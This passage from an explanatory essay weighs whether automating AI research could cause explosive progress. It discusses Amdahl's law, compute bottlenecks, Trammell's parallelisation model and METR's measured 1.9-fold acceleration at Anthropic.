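| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

As σ approaches 1, small differences in it change the limit enormously, but getting near the higher limits takes a lot of labour. With f = 50%, the speedups are as follows.

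| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 20 | 316 |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but a 16-fold difference with 100,000 times as much. Experience with modest increases in labour is therefore weak evidence of where the limit is.

#### When people can change tasks

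These figures assume that researchers stay on their original tasks, but they can switch. Suppose ten people each do one of ten equally necessary tasks, and AI takes over nine of the tasks. All ten people can then work on the last task, which goes ten times as fast if the work divides perfectly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model that includes this movement. If only people can do a share f of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

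(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

This is 1/f times the limit when people are not reassigned. Amdahl's limit of 1/f corresponds to σ = 0 here but to σ = 1/2 in the earlier formula, so a value of σ is hard to interpret without knowing which model it comes from.

With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, his formula gives a limit of 2,000 when people keep about 5% of the tasks, a hundred times the share that Amdahl's law allows for the same limit. But reaching the limit requires unlimited AI labour. If people keep 5% of the tasks and AI supplies 1,000 times as much labour as the human staff, output rises about 515-fold.

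The human share also shrinks as AI improves, so the limit keeps rising. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware only if this share falls fast enough and AI labour also becomes cheap fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and the cost of AI labour was the tighter constraint in 80%. His model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

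### Computing power for experiments

The need for experiments won't necessarily shrink as AI improves, unlike the share of tasks that humans do. Researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of tests. In his 2025 note, Davidson asks how much this would limit AI research if labour became almost unlimited.

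Davidson starts from economists' estimates for other industries, in which ρ ranges from about −1.2 to −0.15. With f = 50%, these values give a maximum speedup between about 2 and 100. An estimate for US manufacturing, σ = 0.7, gives a maximum of about 5. He thinks the true limit for AI research is higher, for several reasons.

The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while AI could increase research labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI research can also reduce the computing power its own experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models.

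Sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A tenfold increase in computing power doesn't allow more of these if the largest runs also become ten times as big. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but other things also changed during that decade, including the number of researchers.

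Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. That part of the argument is close to circular, because it uses his judgement about the maximum speedup, based on his own thinking and conversations with researchers, to choose the value of ρ that is supposed to predict that speedup. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at only 10% to 40%. By an explosion he means gains in under a year, without new hardware, equivalent to 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

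Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the histories of four AI companies. When they counted all research computing power alike, σ was well above 1, which would mean no limit. When they measured it relative to the size of the largest models, σ was close to 0, which would make computing power a strict bottleneck. Which estimate applies depends on whether small experiments are good enough to replace large ones.

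Chan and colleagues consider that question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones. In a July note on the economics of AI research (METR, 2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discuss limits on data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

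### More copies or faster thinking

AI could add research labour by running more copies or by thinking faster. Extra copies help only with work that they can divide, while faster thinking also speeds up reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) combines the two in a comparison of three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
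|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year of work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total computing power, so only the labour differs. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, so by analogy they should expect AutomatedCorp to achieve much more. The best guess in the post is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

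One critic replied that SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's methods don't suit it. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and an ordinary large training run takes longer than the one week it has to work. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed shorter runs and more automated experiments. SlowCorp's poor results would therefore exaggerate the value of extra labour.

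The comparison also leaves out any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from having 50 years to run its experiments, and any difficulty SlowCorp would have fitting experiments into a week. This keeps the focus on labour, but it excludes the serial part of experiments, which is what Amdahl's law is about.

Other critics doubted the value of so many copies. One warned that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that if the penalty for parallel work were harsh, 50 times as many workers might be worth no more than a fivefold increase in speed, but that AutomatedCorp's researchers would still think 50 times as fast.

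Faster thinking has limits too. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with ten days of thinking followed by a ten-day training run, and each round depends on the results of the last. The project takes 200 days. If the thinking can't be divided, extra copies don't help. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the total to 102 days, and even instant thinking can't cut it below 100. But a researcher with better judgement who needed only three rounds would finish in 60 days without thinking any faster.

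### Trammell's model of parallel research

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks how much research labour can usefully work at the same time. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that standard growth models give the wrong answer. One such model appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

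growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

If each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are, then with enough researchers technology could advance at any speed. Trammell gives the counterexample of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the idea that a growing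 population of AI researchers might divide up the easiest work first. Each further doubling would then help less than the last.

Trammell therefore adds parallelisation technology, his term for the tools that let research be divided, coordinated and recombined. Calling its level P, his proposal amounts to replacing S in the formula with

effective research input = the smaller of S and P

An accurate simulator would raise P for the factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell's example from AI research is Anthropic's tools for teams of agents. The Fermat project's platform, which let agents use lemmas before anyone had proved them, would also count.

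#### Experiments in sequence

Trammell gives two reasons why P is limited in AI research. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some of their computations must wait for others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment shorter.

Researchers could not avoid serial steps by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store that held them all.

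A less extreme plan is to run the experiments for every possible outcome at the start. Suppose ten experiments must follow one another, and each has two possible results that call for different next steps. Researchers would have to run 1,023 experiments (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) instead of ten. With 20 experiments in the chain, they would have to run more than a million. The plan works only if they know in advance what each result would lead them to try.

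The other reason is coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicate plans, learn from one another and combine their results. Teams of AI agents have so far had mixed success at this. AI systems should find some of it easier than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their notes. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time rise in P. But the number of AI researchers could keep growing afterwards, and P might not grow as fast.

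#### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the research needed to keep technology growing at the same rate doubles whenever the level of technology doubles, and that after full automation, each doubling of technology quadruples the available research input. The outcome then depends on how quickly P rises. The following growth rates are for λ = 1, starting from 1.

| Rise in P with each doubling of technology | Growth rate after 1 doubling | After 2 | After 3 |
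|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Threefold | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Twofold | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, parallelisation technology keeps up with research input, and growth explodes as in the standard model. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate changes only after each doubling, the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into two years if nothing else intervened. In the middle row, an unlimited number of doublings would take three years, so growth still explodes, but later. In the bottom row, each doubling takes a year and growth never accelerates, though automation could still have raised the growth rate once, at the start.

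Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit for a given job, whereas P rises as people and AI systems find better ways to divide the work. P limits only the benefit of more research input. Trammell notes that AI researchers could still speed up progress through better judgement, or by thinking in more varied ways than today's copies of a single model. He argues that forecasts need an estimate of the limits on parallel work, which hardly anyone has tried to make, but he doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion.

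#### A proposed experiment

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

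A larger group that gets further also faces harder problems, so the results would need careful interpretation. One solution would be to compare 100 agents working for 10 hours with 10 agents working for 100 hours, since both groups do 1,000 agent-hours of work. If the larger group achieves less, the likely cause is that more of the work was done in parallel. But NanoGPT trains in minutes, so the experiment would show little about research that must wait months for a training run.

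Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, researchers could have looked for both at once. If one helps only when combined with the other, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative.

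The main measure combines scores on many benchmarks into one index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

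Even if a speedup were known to be exactly 1.9 and due entirely to AI, the limit could not be calculated from it, because Amdahl's formula gives the same overall speedup for very different combinations of the share of work accelerated and how much faster that share becomes.

| Share that AI leaves untouched | Speedup of the rest | Overall speedup | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 1.9 | None |
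| 10% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 1.9 | 2 |

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, models AI's effect on a field as a function of the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. One measured speedup can't determine all three quantities.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. This is evidence against a speedup limit close to 2, but not against a limit of 10. If AI left 10% of the work untouched, it would have to speed up the rest by only slightly more than 1.9 times to produce an overall speedup of 1.9, so the bottleneck would be hard to notice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation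 leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but we can't tell from the 1.9 figure whether it will.

A steady pace would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose AI writes most of a company's code, but its models keep improving at the same rate as before. Amdahl's law would predict this if coding were a small part of the work or people had become the bottleneck. But progress would also be steady if AI doubled the amount of useful research while ideas became twice as hard to find.

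METR's estimate is about a whole company's progress, while a serial fraction describes how the time spent on a particular job is divided. Newman proposed listing every activity in AI research and tracking how many of them AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times. If companies also knew how long each activity originally took, they could work out how much of the work AI had not sped up. To find out how much of that work is serial, they would also have to record which activities had to wait for others and which waited only because too few people were available.
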